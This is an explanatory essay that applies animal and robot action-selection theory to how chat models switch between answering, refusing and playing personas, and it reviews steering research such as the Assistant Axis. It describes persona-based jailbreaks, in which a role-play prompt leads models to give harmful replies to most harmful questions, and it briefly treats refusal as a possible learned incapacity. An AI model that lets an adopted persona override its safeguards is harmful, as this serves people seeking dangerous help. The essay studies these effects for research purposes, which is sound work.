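# What action-selection research on animals predicts about persona and refusal switching in chat models

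## What action selection means and how a chat model changes mode

Action selection is the problem of deciding which of several competing activities to do next. The usual example is a hungry and thirsty animal somewhere between food and water. It can't eat and drink at once, so it has to choose which to do first and when to switch to the other. A cleaning robot with a dirty floor and a low battery has the same problem. In *Modelling natural action selection*, Prescott, Bryson and Seth (2007) treat the problem as common to all autonomous beings, natural or artificial.

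The term also covers the mechanism that chooses between actions, if there is one. Prescott and colleagues repeat a test for whether a part of the brain is such a mechanism. The part must take in information about the body and the surroundings, work out how urgent each action is, settle conflicts by urgency, and allow the chosen action while suppressing the others. But they also say an animal might change from one whole pattern of behaviour to another without any identifiable switch inside it.

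Chat models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, get into situations that look similar. Suppose a user has spent twenty turns on a story in which the model plays a smuggler, and then asks, half in the scene and half out of it, how to get a real parcel past customs. The model could answer, refuse, or stay in character and say something useless. It can hardly do all three in one reply, so it has to select one, and it may then continue that way for several turns. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, and roboticists have models of how an animal or a robot chooses what to do, how long it keeps doing it, and how the choice goes wrong. We need a few more terms to ask whether those models also apply to chat models.

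A *drive* is a tendency towards one activity whose strength depends on internal state and outside cues. For example, thirst grows as an animal becomes dehydrated, and the sight of water strengthens it. For chat models, the word is only an analogy. A *mode* is a recognisable way of replying, such as answering, refusing or playing a character, that can last for several sentences or turns. A *persona* is the character a chat model speaks as, by default a helpful assistant. A *bout* is an unbroken run of the same activity or mode, so twenty consecutive turns of playing a smuggler make one bout.

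*Switching cost* is whatever an animal or machine loses by changing from one activity to another. An animal loses mostly the time it spends walking between food and water, when it neither eats nor drinks. A chat model needs about the same computation to produce the next word in any mode, so the loss falls mainly on the user, who loses the thread of a scene or gets half an answer. A biologist can explain why an animal keeps drinking by pointing to the walk it saves, but that explanation doesn't apply to chat models. If they stick to a mode, something else must cause it, so theories borrowed from animal research need to be applied with care.

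### How a chat model produces a reply

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust a large network's parameters until it can predict the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing by all kinds of people. To continue a courtroom drama or a forum quarrel, the network has to write in the voice of whoever is speaking. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists heroes, villains, philosophers and programmers among the characters a network learns this way. In post-training, developers train the same network further to write as a good assistant would, until that voice becomes the default.

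*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant as the identity that models typically default to, one of many personas they can represent. A role-play prompt is often enough to bring out another. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this picture into a theory that is a serious rival to any from ethology.

When a user sends a message, software joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the earlier messages and the new message into one text, the transcript. The network uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the transcript and runs the network again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

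The only explicit selection in this loop is between tokens. A refusal is a sequence of tokens that a reader recognises as a refusal, and the network need not have a part that corresponds to the choice to refuse. The same problem arises with animals. In *Natural action selection, modeling*, Seth and Bryson (2009) note that selection often appears to happen at several levels, from whether to eat, drink or rest down to which grasp to use on a cup, but that a system with no hierarchy may produce behaviour that looks hierarchical.

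A model that chooses one token at a time can still produce bouts of one behavior. If a response happens to begin with "I can't help with", every later token depends partly on those words, and the model is much less likely to switch suddenly to giving a full set of instructions.

### What lasts from one turn to the next

OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* requires the developer to send the full conversation history every time. Both companies also offer to store the history for the developer, but that only changes who keeps the text. Between turns, a plain chat model keeps only the transcript and whatever can be computed from it.

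Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, write this arrangement as

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where the reply $y_t$ is a draw from a distribution that depends on the public history $H_{t-1}$ and the new message $x_t$, and on nothing more. They prove that an agent of this kind cannot properly host a game of hangman. Suppose the letters on the board are C, A and a blank, so that the secret could be "cat" or "car", and the player guesses T. If the secret is "cat", the host must fill in the blank; if it is "car", the host must say no. But the history is the same in both cases, so the distribution over replies is the same too, and it cannot be right for both.

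To test this on real models, the researchers copied a game partway through and continued each copy separately. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that still fitted the board. Ordinary chat models failed this test at every size, but keeping private notes from turn to turn restored consistency. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) describes a more everyday case, though from only five games on one account. ChatGPT said in all five that it had picked a number, and in four it made one up when the player asked for it.

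As with the secret word, an earlier mode can affect a later one only through text. After a chat model refuses, only the wording of the refusal carries over to later turns. If an experimenter types a refusal into the history by hand, which Anthropic's interface permits, it affects the next reply exactly as the same words from the model would have, even if the model would almost never have refused at that point.

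A thirsty animal gets thirstier while it eats, and drinking reduces the thirst that prompted it. The animal's hormones and ongoing neural activity persist when it switches activities. By contrast, a chat conversation left overnight resumes from the same text and, apart from any timestamps, the same state. So any animal model in which drives build up over time has to be translated into something text can carry before it yields a prediction about a chat model.

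An engineer can also add such a state from outside the model. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, kept a running "mood" in a separate program, updated it each turn by an equation with momentum, and fed it back to a small language model as part of the prompt. The model was tested on a scripted 25-turn conversation that turned hostile and then conciliatory. With moderate momentum, the mood recovered in all five runs when the conversation did, but with high momentum it never recovered. The comparison condition had no running mood, so, as Subaharan points out, it showed no dependence on the past by construction. Because Subaharan measured the added variable, the results don't show how far a plain chat model's modes depend on its past through the transcript.

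Some products now give the model more than the transcript. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply. Baldelli and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning after each turn, but that is out of date for some models. OpenAI offers a setting that puts available reasoning from earlier turns back into the input, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes models that can use their earlier reasoning if the developer's code sends it back. Memory features also carry information between conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that condenses a ChatGPT user's past chats into context for new ones.

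All of this is additional input, and it doesn't amount to a hormone. But the user may never see it, so two conversations that look identical on the screen can be in different states. It also makes experiments harder. On Anthropic's models with preserved thinking, each piece of reasoning is tied to the exact history before it. If an experimenter edits an earlier message, the request either fails or goes through without the reasoning that followed the edit, so the experimenter can't change one earlier turn and keep everything else the same.

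### The baseline a borrowed theory has to beat

The least that any theory of switching has to beat is the guess that history does not matter: the mode of a reply depends only on the system prompt and the latest user message. With $m$ for the mode, $s$ for the system prompt, $H$ for the earlier turns and $x$ for the latest message, the guess is

$$P(m \mid s, H, x) = P(m \mid s, x)$$

*Carry-over* is any effect of an earlier turn on a later reply when the later request is held fixed. Under the baseline, there is no carry-over in mode.

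This account explains a lot for something so simple. If the model playing the smuggler refuses the customs question, the most likely reason is that it would have refused the same question without the story. Explaining that doesn't require a conflict between a role-playing drive and a refusing drive. Ethology has a similar old rule that researchers should not credit an animal with higher faculties when lower ones explain what it did. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of behavioural tests for AI, traces the rule to Morgan. Seth and Bryson likewise ask whether a simpler model of action selection would account for the data equally well.

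The baseline is false as a claim about replies in general. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models answer later turns of real conversations with either the full history or the current message alone. A fifth model judged the replies without history to be substantially worse. This is unsurprising, since people write follow-ups that mean nothing by themselves. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a light travel laptop, adds a budget, and then writes "Not that one." A reply to those three words alone will be poor for reasons unrelated to the model's mode.

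A fair test therefore needs a final request that makes sense without the earlier conversation. Such requests are common enough, since Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of user turns in the conversations they studied could stand alone.

They also give examples of the model's earlier replies making later ones worse. In one, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for code that used another method, t-SNE. When the input included the earlier reply, the model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the new code, which caused a bug. The new code was correct when the earlier reply was left out.

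Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured this kind of effect across five models and six kinds of task. In finished conversations, they kept the user's messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged". The average score of the final reply rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 0.069. It was 0.068 when they repeated the filler to match the length of the original replies, so the shorter history does not explain the gain. They also replaced replies one at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement helped in 63.7% of these conversations, though most replacements changed nothing. So a model's own earlier words do affect its later replies, but the effect is small on average and concentrated in a few turns. These results measure only task scores,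 and a model can answer badly because of its history without changing mode.

*Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text by giving them one personality and later in the same conversation its opposite. The models mostly adopted the new personality, but expressed it more weakly. A model told to be low in openness scored 1.0 on a standard personality questionnaire when that was its only instruction, and 2.3 when it had first been told the opposite. If the same final instruction produces different scores depending on what came before it, the baseline fails for persona too, at least in this setting.

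### Redescribing a switch and predicting one

Saying that the old personality in that experiment had inertia, or that its drive had not yet died down, only redescribes the switch in the vocabulary of animals. Either description fits the numbers, but it would fit many others as well, and no result could have counted against it. The input may simply have contained two contradictory instructions. Prescott and colleagues ask whether a model of action selection makes predictions, and a prediction has to be able to fail. For example, if leaving a role takes a stronger cue than staying out of it, a series of increasingly serious requests should break a role-play at a different point from the one at which the same requests, in reverse order, let it resume. An experimenter could test for that gap and find none.

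The nearest thing to a direct application falls on the side of redescription, and openly so. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, sorted a commercial chat model's replies in one 86-turn conversation into normal answers, refusals, and talk about its own role, and treated these as competing regimes. The raw tendency to refuse is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(A - C)}}$$

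where $A$ is the pressure from safety policies and similar constraints, $C$ is the model's competence at the task, and $\beta$ sets how sharply refusal responds to the difference. This looks a lot like two drives in competition. But Lee infers $A$ and $C$ from the context and the replies themselves, so a refusal is itself a reason to think that $A$ was high, and the formula can hardly be wrong about the conversation it describes. Lee calls it a descriptive device and leaves replication and causes to later work. To turn it into a prediction, someone would need to measure the pressure separately, before the reply. Nor does the idea come from ethology. Lee's analogy is learned helplessness, a state in which an animal that has met repeated unpleasant events beyond its control stops trying even when trying would work.

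*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) borrows designs from ethology, including studies of how animals trade one motivation against another, to find out which topics a model returns to. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks whether models' reports of their own motivation are related to their choices, effort and performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, compares the study of machine behaviour with ethology in general terms. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether a model of action selection predicts when a chat model changes persona or starts or stops refusing. The link between the two fields is largely untested, and most of the relevant experiments were designed to answer other questions.

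## How models of animals and robots settle competition between drives

The simplest way to choose between drives is to always serve the strongest one. Suppose an animal has a thirst of 10.1 and a hunger of 10. Each sip or bite takes one unit of time and lowers the matching drive by 0.2, and the walk between the water and the food takes ten units. The animal starts at the water and takes a sip, which lowers its thirst to 9.9. Hunger is now stronger, so it walks to the food and takes a bite. That lowers its hunger to 9.8, which makes thirst stronger again, so it walks back to the water. After 110 units, it has eaten or drunk only ten times and spent the other hundred units walking. In the same time, it could have taken fifty sips, walked to the food once and taken fifty bites, which would have removed almost all its thirst and hunger.

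This alternation, called dithering, is a fault only because the walk takes time. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015) point out in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* that if switching took no time, the rule would be the best one available. The animal would bring the two drives level and then reduce them together.

An animal that drinks until its thirst is gone also takes a risk, because a predator may force it to flee before it has eaten anything. Marshall and colleagues therefore score a simulated animal when it is interrupted by adding the squares of its food and water deficits. A lower score is better. Cutting a deficit from 10 to 9 takes 19 off the score, but cutting it from 2 to 1 takes off only 3. So a good mechanism keeps the animal at one activity long enough to justify the walk, but not so long that the other deficit stays large.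 Real animals seem to make a similar trade-off. In experiments on several species, animals made longer visits and switched less often when their food sources were farther apart.

### Two ways to make an activity last

In 1985, Houston and Sumida proposed a model in which an activity strengthens itself. In Marshall and colleagues' notation, the drive $v$ is the deficit $x$ plus a feedback term $f$:

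$$v = x + f, \qquad \dot f = -\beta \dot x - \alpha f$$

A dot means a rate of change. While the animal eats, its food deficit falls, so $-\beta\dot x$ is positive and the feedback grows. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly eating feeds back on the drive, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the feedback fades. If $\beta$ is greater than 1, the drive to eat rises during the first few mouthfuls, even though the deficit is falling. Later the feedback levels off while the deficit keeps falling, and the animal eventually switches to drinking. The feedback fades during an interruption, so the animal is more likely to return to its food after a short interruption than after a long one.

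In Ludlow's 1976 model, the current activity inhibits all the others until one is strong enough to overcome the inhibition, take over and inhibit the rest. Blumberg drew on this idea in *Old Tricks, New Dogs* (1997) to build animated creatures, including a virtual dog called Silas. The strength of the inhibition, or gain, controls how persistent the dog is. With a gain of 1.5, a dog that is eating continues until its thirst is one and a half times its hunger. If both start at 10, it eats until its hunger is below about 6.7. With a gain close to 1, the dog dithers because tiny changes make it switch.

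Ludlow also included something like boredom. Interest in an activity falls the longer it goes on, which gives less important activities a turn. Blumberg adds that interest can also fall when an activity isn't making the expected progress. Without something like this, an animal could get stuck on an activity that isn't working, such as a dog scratching all day at a door nobody will open.

The two models are hard to tell apart. Both can account for what animals do after interruptions of different lengths, and Houston and Sumida compared them and found that they generally produce similar patterns of behaviour.

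### A bonus for the current mode

An example with a chat model shows why. The numbers are invented, and we don't know whether a chat model has anything that corresponds to them. Suppose the tendency to answer has a constant strength of 5. The tendency to refuse rises from 0 to 10 as a user's requests become more alarming, then falls back to 0 as they become harmless again. Whichever mode the model is already in gets a bonus of 1.

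If answering has a fixed strength of 5 and the current behavior gets a bonus of 1, a model that starts by answering switches to refusing when the strength of refusing rises above 6. Refusing then gets the bonus, so the model goes back to answering only when the strength of refusing, before the bonus, drops below 4.

| Strength of refusing, in order | 3 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
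| Mode with no bonus | answer | refuse | refuse | refuse | answer | answer |
| Mode with a bonus of 1 | answer | answer | refuse | refuse | refuse | answer |

At an alarm level of 5.5, the model with the bonus answers if alarm has been rising and refuses if it has been falling. Between 4 and 6, you need to know the previous mode to predict the next one, which is called hysteresis. The gap between the switching points is always twice the bonus, so with no bonus, both switches happen at 5.

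The switching points stay the same if, instead of adding a bonus to the current mode, we subtract 1 from the other mode. While the model answers, refusing has to pass 6 to exceed answering's 5 after the subtraction. While it refuses, answering counts as 4 and wins once refusing drops below 4. Even a perfect record of the replies therefore couldn't show whether the model strengthens the current mode or weakens the other. To find out, a researcher would have to measure or interfere with what happens inside the model.

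The bonus prevents needless switching when two strengths are nearly equal, but a bonus that is too large leaves the model stuck in one behavior. If the strength of refusing alternates between 4.8 and 5.2 from turn to turn, a model with no bonus switches every turn, while a model with a bonus of 1 keeps doing what it was doing. That same bonus also keeps the model answering when refusing reaches 5.9 and is clearly stronger. With a bonus larger than 5, the model in this example would never switch, however alarming the requests became.

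### Why strong inhibition pulls two drives apart

A fixed bonus is cruder than the animal models, in which the advantage of the current activity grows and fades. Marshall and colleagues combined feedback and inhibition in one pair of equations:

$$\dot v_1 = c_1 \dot x_1 + c_2 x_1 + c_3 v_1 + c_4 v_2$$

$$\dot v_2 = c_1 \dot x_2 + c_2 x_2 + c_3 v_2 + c_4 v_1$$

Here $v_1$ could be the drive to eat and $x_1$ the food deficit, with $v_2$ and $x_2$ for water. The animal always goes for the larger drive. The terms on the right of the first equation work as follows:

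- $c_1 \dot x_1$ is the effect of a changing deficit. If $c_1$ is 1 and the other constants are 0, the drive simply follows the deficit, and we are back at the simplest rule. A value below 1 gives positive feedback, because eating then lowers the drive by less than it lowers the deficit, or even raises it.
- $c_2 x_1$ is the steady push from the deficit itself. An animal that lacks food keeps getting a push towards eating.
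- $c_3 v_1$, with $c_3$ negative, is decay. The stronger the drive, the faster it fades. The researchers set $c_2 = -c_3$, so that without inhibition or eating, the drive settles at the same level as the deficit.
- $c_4 v_2$ is the effect of the rival drive. If $c_4$ is negative, thirst reduces the drive to eat. If it is zero, the equations become Houston and Sumida's model.

Here both drives inhibit each other all the time, each in proportion to its strength, whereas in Ludlow's model only the current activity inhibits the others.

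The researchers placed a simulated animal midway between food and water, with nearly equal deficits of each, and worked out how well it would do on average if an interruption could come at any moment. They varied the constants, the walking time and the chance of interruption. For every combination of walking time and interruption rate, the best constants made inhibition stronger than decay ($c_4 < c_3 < 0$).

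The reason is easiest to see if we hold the two deficits equal and constant, and subtract the second equation from the first:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(v_1 - v_2) = (c_3 - c_4)(v_1 - v_2)$$

If inhibition is stronger than decay, $c_3 - c_4$ is positive, and any difference between the drives grows. For example, with deficits of 10, $c_2 = 2$, decay of strength 2 and inhibition of strength 3, the slightly stronger drive rises to 10 and pushes the other down to 0. If the stronger drive is hunger, the animal has to eat for a good while before thirst can overtake it. With inhibition of strength 1, the difference shrinks instead, and both drives settle at about 6.7, so close together that a bite or a sip is enough to reverse their order.

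The benefit was reliable but modest. All settings with positive feedback and with inhibition stronger than decay came within 3% of the best score found, while the gap between the best and worst settings averaged a little over 12%. The best setting varied unpredictably with walking time and interruption rate, so the simulation supports a general kind of mechanism but gives little evidence for precise values.

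Bout length is also weak evidence for or against the model, because the model can produce bouts that get longer or shorter over time. In the example the researchers plotted with inhibition, bouts are irregular and get longer, and some records of barbary doves look similar. A rival model from neuroscience produces bouts that get shorter, but Marshall and colleagues' model can do that too with different settings.

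The evidence is better that some nervous systems choose between behaviours through competing circuits that inhibit each other. A puff of air can make a fruit fly larva either hunch or swing its head. *Feeding state-dependent neuropeptidergic modulation of reciprocally interconnected inhibitory neurons biases sensorimotor decisions* traces this choice to neurons that inhibit one another, whose balance shifts with how recently the larva has fed. Other nervous systems use a single shared network, in which different combinations of active neurons produce different behaviours. *Interneuronal Mechanism for Tinbergen's Hierarchical Model of Behavioral Choice* contrasts this arrangement with separate circuits that inhibit each other. A chat model could switch modes in either of these ways or in some other way.

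If answering and refusing strongly suppress each other inside a chat model, small differences between requests should sometimes produce large differences between replies, with few replies falling between a full answer and a refusal. This prediction rests on analogy, and testing it wouldn't do much to distinguish mutual suppression from a simple threshold with no inhibition, which would produce the same pattern.

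### Robots with more than two drives

A robot may have to choose among dozens of actions, and its designer has to decide how they are connected. In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks used fixed priorities. His robots had layers, each of which linked sensors to movements for one purpose, such as avoiding objects or exploring. A higher layer could replace a lower layer's output with its own, but a lower layer couldn't interrupt a higher one. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, note that this gives fast reactions and works well for robots with a few goals. But the designer has to rank the layers in advance, which becomes harder as the robot gets more complex. A chat product with a filter that blocked every reply it classed as dangerous would have the same strengths and weaknesses.

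Pattie Maes replaced the fixed order with a network in which each action is a node, and activation spreads from the robot's goals and from what it perceives. Hunger activates "eat". If no food is within reach, "eat" can't run, so it passes activation to "approach food". The robot performs an action once its node can run and has enough activation.

*Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) tested this design and several others in the same simulated world. Each design controlled a small animal that had to find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards, keep clean, sleep in its den and reproduce. Tyrrell scored the designs on genetic fitness, based on how often the animal mated in its lifetime, and ran each one 6,600 times across four versions of the world.

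| Mechanism | How it chooses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Extended free-flow hierarchy | Combines the preferences of all drives and picks one action at the end | 8.31 |
| Drives | Serves the strongest drive | 6.23 |
| Rigid hierarchy | Picks one winner at each level, from general aim down to action | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's reservoirs | Serves the drive with the most pressure, part of which builds up over time | 2.71 |
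| Maes's spreading activation | Spreads activation between actions until one passes a threshold | 0.25 |

Maes's design did badly because "approach water" received activation only through "drink". When the animal was standing on food and could see water in the distance, "drink" and "approach water" kept increasing each other's activation, while no other behavior did the same for "eat", even though "eat" could run immediately. After a few rounds, "approach water" had more activation than "eat", and the animal left the food. The design also reset the winning action's activation to zero each time, which penalized continuing the current activity. Tyrrell tried several repairs and many parameter settings, but the problem remained.

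Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology, compared motivation to water filling a reservoir. In Tyrrell's first version of this mechanism, an animal that went a long time without mating built up so much pressure to reproduce that it neglected predators. Tyrrell put limits on the reservoirs, but their levels still drifted away from what the animal needed. Tyrrell argues that how long an animal has been hungry shouldn't matter in itself, because the best action depends only on the animal's present state and what is likely to happen next. The mechanism's one merit was that it behaved more single-mindedly than any other in the test.

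It may seem odd that serving the strongest drive came second, given how badly it did at the start of this section. Tyrrell's first version of that mechanism did dither. It calculated the drive to drink only from the animal's lack of water, and ignored whether there was any water nearby. The improved version used

$$0.95 \times (d + d w)$$

where $d$ is the water deficit and $w$ is the strength of the best water source the animal can perceive or remember. With a deficit of 0.4, the drive is 0.38 when there is no water in sight and 0.76 when the animal is standing at a good pool. It rises as the animal gets closer, so the animal tends to finish what it has started. After Tyrrell made similar changes to several drives, the dithering stopped.

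So outside cues can produce persistence without any bonus for the current activity. In a chat model, the transcript is itself a cue. Twenty turns of a smuggling story may make a twenty-first more likely just because the text looks like a smuggling story, so an experimenter can't conclude from a long bout that the model has anything like feedback or inhibition.

### Combining preferences or concentrating on one goal

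The best-performing mechanism in Tyrrell's comparison was a free-flow hierarchy, an extended version of a robot controller by Rosenblatt and Payton. In a rigid hierarchy, the animal first chooses a general aim, such as avoiding a hazard, and then ignores everything else. In a free-flow hierarchy, every drive passes its preferences down to the individual actions, and the animal chooses only at that level. Suppose there is a hazard to the north and food to the west. A rigid hierarchy that has chosen to avoid the hazard sends the animal directly south. A free-flow hierarchy sends it west, which takes it away from the hazard and closer to the food. Tyrrell calls such an action a compromise candidate.

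The first version of this design, which let every drive contribute to the choice of action, scored zero. Almost every drive favored movement to some degree, so the movement actions collected the most support, and the animal walked about without ever eating, drinking or mating. Tyrrell then reduced the support for actions whose benefits were distant or uncertain, and changed how preferences combined so that many weak ones couldn't simply add up. The score of 8.31 comes from this much-altered version.

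Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* challenged the conclusion using Tyrrell's own simulated world. At every step, Bryson's system, Edmund, checks a short list of drives in order of priority, then follows only one branch of a plan. Fleeing comes before mating, and mating before looking for food. Some drives, such as looking around for predators, drop out for several steps after running so they can't take up all the animal's time. Edmund's design is much simpler, but it gives up nearly all compromise candidates.

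In Tyrrell's standard world, Edmund scored 9.12 against 8.09 for the free-flow hierarchy. Edmund also scored higher in two of the three variants, but lost the third by 11.23 to 13.38. Bryson reports no significant difference across all four worlds. When Bryson made food much scarcer, Edmund's lead in the standard world widened, with scores of 8.17 and 4.77, but it still lost in the third variant.

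Edmund used 26 thresholds, while the free-flow hierarchy used 264 weights. Bryson concludes that an animal or robot may do better by ignoring some of what it could perceive, because a simpler system is easier to design or evolve. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Bryson knew which score to beat and chose six of the thresholds by testing random combinations in 4,400 trials. Still, the result undermines the claim that good selection requires every drive to influence every choice.

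For a chat model, a compromise candidate might be a scene in which the smuggler's honest cousin explains how to fill in a customs form, which continues the story and answers the lawful part of the question. A model that worked more like Edmund would drop the story, deal with the question, and perhaps return to the story afterwards. Both could be good replies. We can't infer which design a chat model resembles from Tyrrell's and Bryson's scores, because those scores depend on one simulated world and nobody trained the systems they tested on text.

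### A central switch

When competitors inhibit each other directly, the number of connections grows quickly as competitors are added. If each of $n$ competitors inhibits every other, the system needs $n(n-1)$ connections, which is 380 for twenty competitors. If each has one connection to a central selector and one back, it needs only $2n$, or 40. Adding a twenty-first competitor takes forty more connections in the first design and two in the second. Redgrave and colleagues use this argument to explain why vertebrates might have evolved a central selector, which they propose is the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain.

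In one account, the output cells of the basal ganglia are active by default and inhibit the parts of the brain that produce movement. Systems that could control the body signal to the basal ganglia how urgent their actions are, on a common scale that allows feeding to be compared with fleeing. The basal ganglia then lift the inhibition for the most urgent action and keep or increase it for the others. If a drug keeps the inhibition lifted in one of the pathways of a rat's brain, the rat seems unable to stop itself from turning towards anything that touches its whiskers and biting it if it can.

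Redgrave and colleagues expect much selection to take place throughout the brain, without any specialised part, rather than all of it in the basal ganglia. Prescott (2007) argues in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?* that jellyfish coordinate swimming and feeding largely without specialised selectors, but that a central selector may have become necessary in vertebrates as their brains grew and connections required more resources. This argument gives no reason to expect a central switch in a chat model, because its designers fix the pattern of connections before training and the model doesn't need new wiring for each new mode. Researchers would have to find any such switch by experiment.

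### What counts as good selection

Redgrave and colleagues give three criteria for a good switching mechanism. Clean switching means that a competitor with a slight edge wins quickly and completely. Absence of distortion means that the losers don't interfere with the winner's action after the contest. Persistence prevents dithering between closely matched competitors. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) adds the basic requirement that, other things being equal, the most strongly supported action should win.

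The criteria of clean switching and persistence are compatible if the edge includes the bonus. In the earlier example, refusing would have a slight edge at 5.5 on the way up without the bonus, but with it the model keeps answering. Persistence raises the level at which the model switches, and clean switching requires the switch to be complete when it happens.

The 2024 study tested these criteria on a small wheeled robot with a model of the basal ganglia. The robot had a simulated fear, which kept it near the walls and faded with time, and a simulated hunger, which grew until the robot carried small cylinders to a lit corner. In a 240-second run described in the preprint, the robot stayed near the walls until hunger took over at around 50 seconds, then looked for a cylinder. It performed its actions in long bouts and never fully selected more than one at a time.

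The researchers then changed the level of simulated dopamine, a chemical that in animals affects how readily the basal ganglia release an action. With too little, the robot slowed down and eventually couldn't start moving. With too much, losing actions interfered with the winning action's movements, and the robot sometimes switched actions more often as well. Levels far above or below normal could leave it stuck in what the researchers call a behavioural trap. One setting can therefore cause several different failures, and a fault in the robot's movements isn't enough to tell whether its drives were too evenly matched or its selector was too permissive.

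The preprint also gives labels that an evaluator could adapt for chat models. Each action has a gate between 0, fully closed, and 1, fully open. Selection is clean if one gate is at least 0.95 open and all the others are below 0.05. It is distorted if one is fully open and another partly open, and multiple if two or more are fully open. A chat model has no gate that anyone can read this way, so an evaluator would have to judge from the text. A refusal that still gives half of the requested instructions might count as distorted.

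A mixed reply isn't always a failure. In Tyrrell's example, food leads an animal avoiding a hazard to walk west instead of south, and it does so without hesitation. Its behavior would be distorted if it set off west but kept swerving. A chat model's reply that explains how to declare a parcel but declines to explain how to hide one is a similar compromise. An evaluator who counted every mixture of answering and refusing as interference would mark that reply as a fault.

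## Whether persona and refusal compete inside a chat model

Unlike a simulated animal, a chat model has no drives chosen by a designer, so researchers have to search the trained network for something that acts like a drive. The best candidates so far are activation directions, which are patterns in the network's internal activity that track a trait or a kind of reply. If a persona has one direction and refusal has another, an experimenter can strengthen either and see what happens to the other.

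### How researchers find a direction and steer along it

A network processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. The smaller Llama model in the experiments below has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. To find a direction for cheerfulness, say, a researcher records the activations at one layer while the model writes cheerfully and again while it writes gloomily, averages each set, and subtracts:

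$$v = \bar h_{\text{cheerful}} - \bar h_{\text{gloomy}}$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (6, 2) for cheerful text and (2, 2) for gloomy text. Subtracting the gloomy average from the cheerful one gives $v$ = (4, 0), so only the first number tracks mood. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes using the same subtraction to obtain "persona vectors" for personality traits.

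Steering means adding a multiple of the direction while the model is working:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an activation of (3, 5) becomes (7, 5). If the replies then become more cheerful, the direction affects mood and doesn't just accompany it. An experimenter can also remove a direction. With $\hat v$ for $v$ scaled to length 1, the operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, \hat v\rangle \hat v$$

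which turns (3, 5) into (0, 5) and leaves everything unrelated to mood alone.

A direction has some of the properties of a drive. Its strength depends on what is in the transcript, and strengthening it can make an activity more likely. But the activity doesn't satisfy it the way eating satisfies hunger. The researcher also chooses which kinds of text to contrast, and a direction made from cheerful and gloomy text can't show whether the network has two opposing moods or one scale with two ends.

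### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates its default assistant from the other characters it can play. They drew up 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They paired every prompt with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 replies per role from each of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Another model classified each reply as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and for replies in which the model answered as itself. They defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average minus the average of the fully played roles.

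As a check, they computed the direction along which the roles differed most. At the middle layer of each model, its cosine with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71. (A cosine is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.) The assistant lay almost at one end of this direction, so the characters a model can play seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

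To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models usually took on these roles while still saying they were AI systems. When steered away from the assistant, they more often became the character. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen normally named the laboratory that developed it, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma invented mostly nonhuman ones. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

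The axis is a single scale, so a move towards a role is by definition a move away from the assistant. It therefore can't show that an assistant drive and a role-playing drive inhibit each other, although the change looks a little like one drive giving way to another.

Lu and colleagues tested models on 1,100 prompts that pair a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it. Without steering, the models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions without the persona. Steering towards the assistant made harmful replies much rarer, but it raised refusals only slightly, and only in some models. Mostly, the models still answered, but with something harmless. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, proposed boycotts instead of the vandalism it had proposed without steering. If persona and refusal competed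 with each other, weakening the persona should have produced many more refusals.

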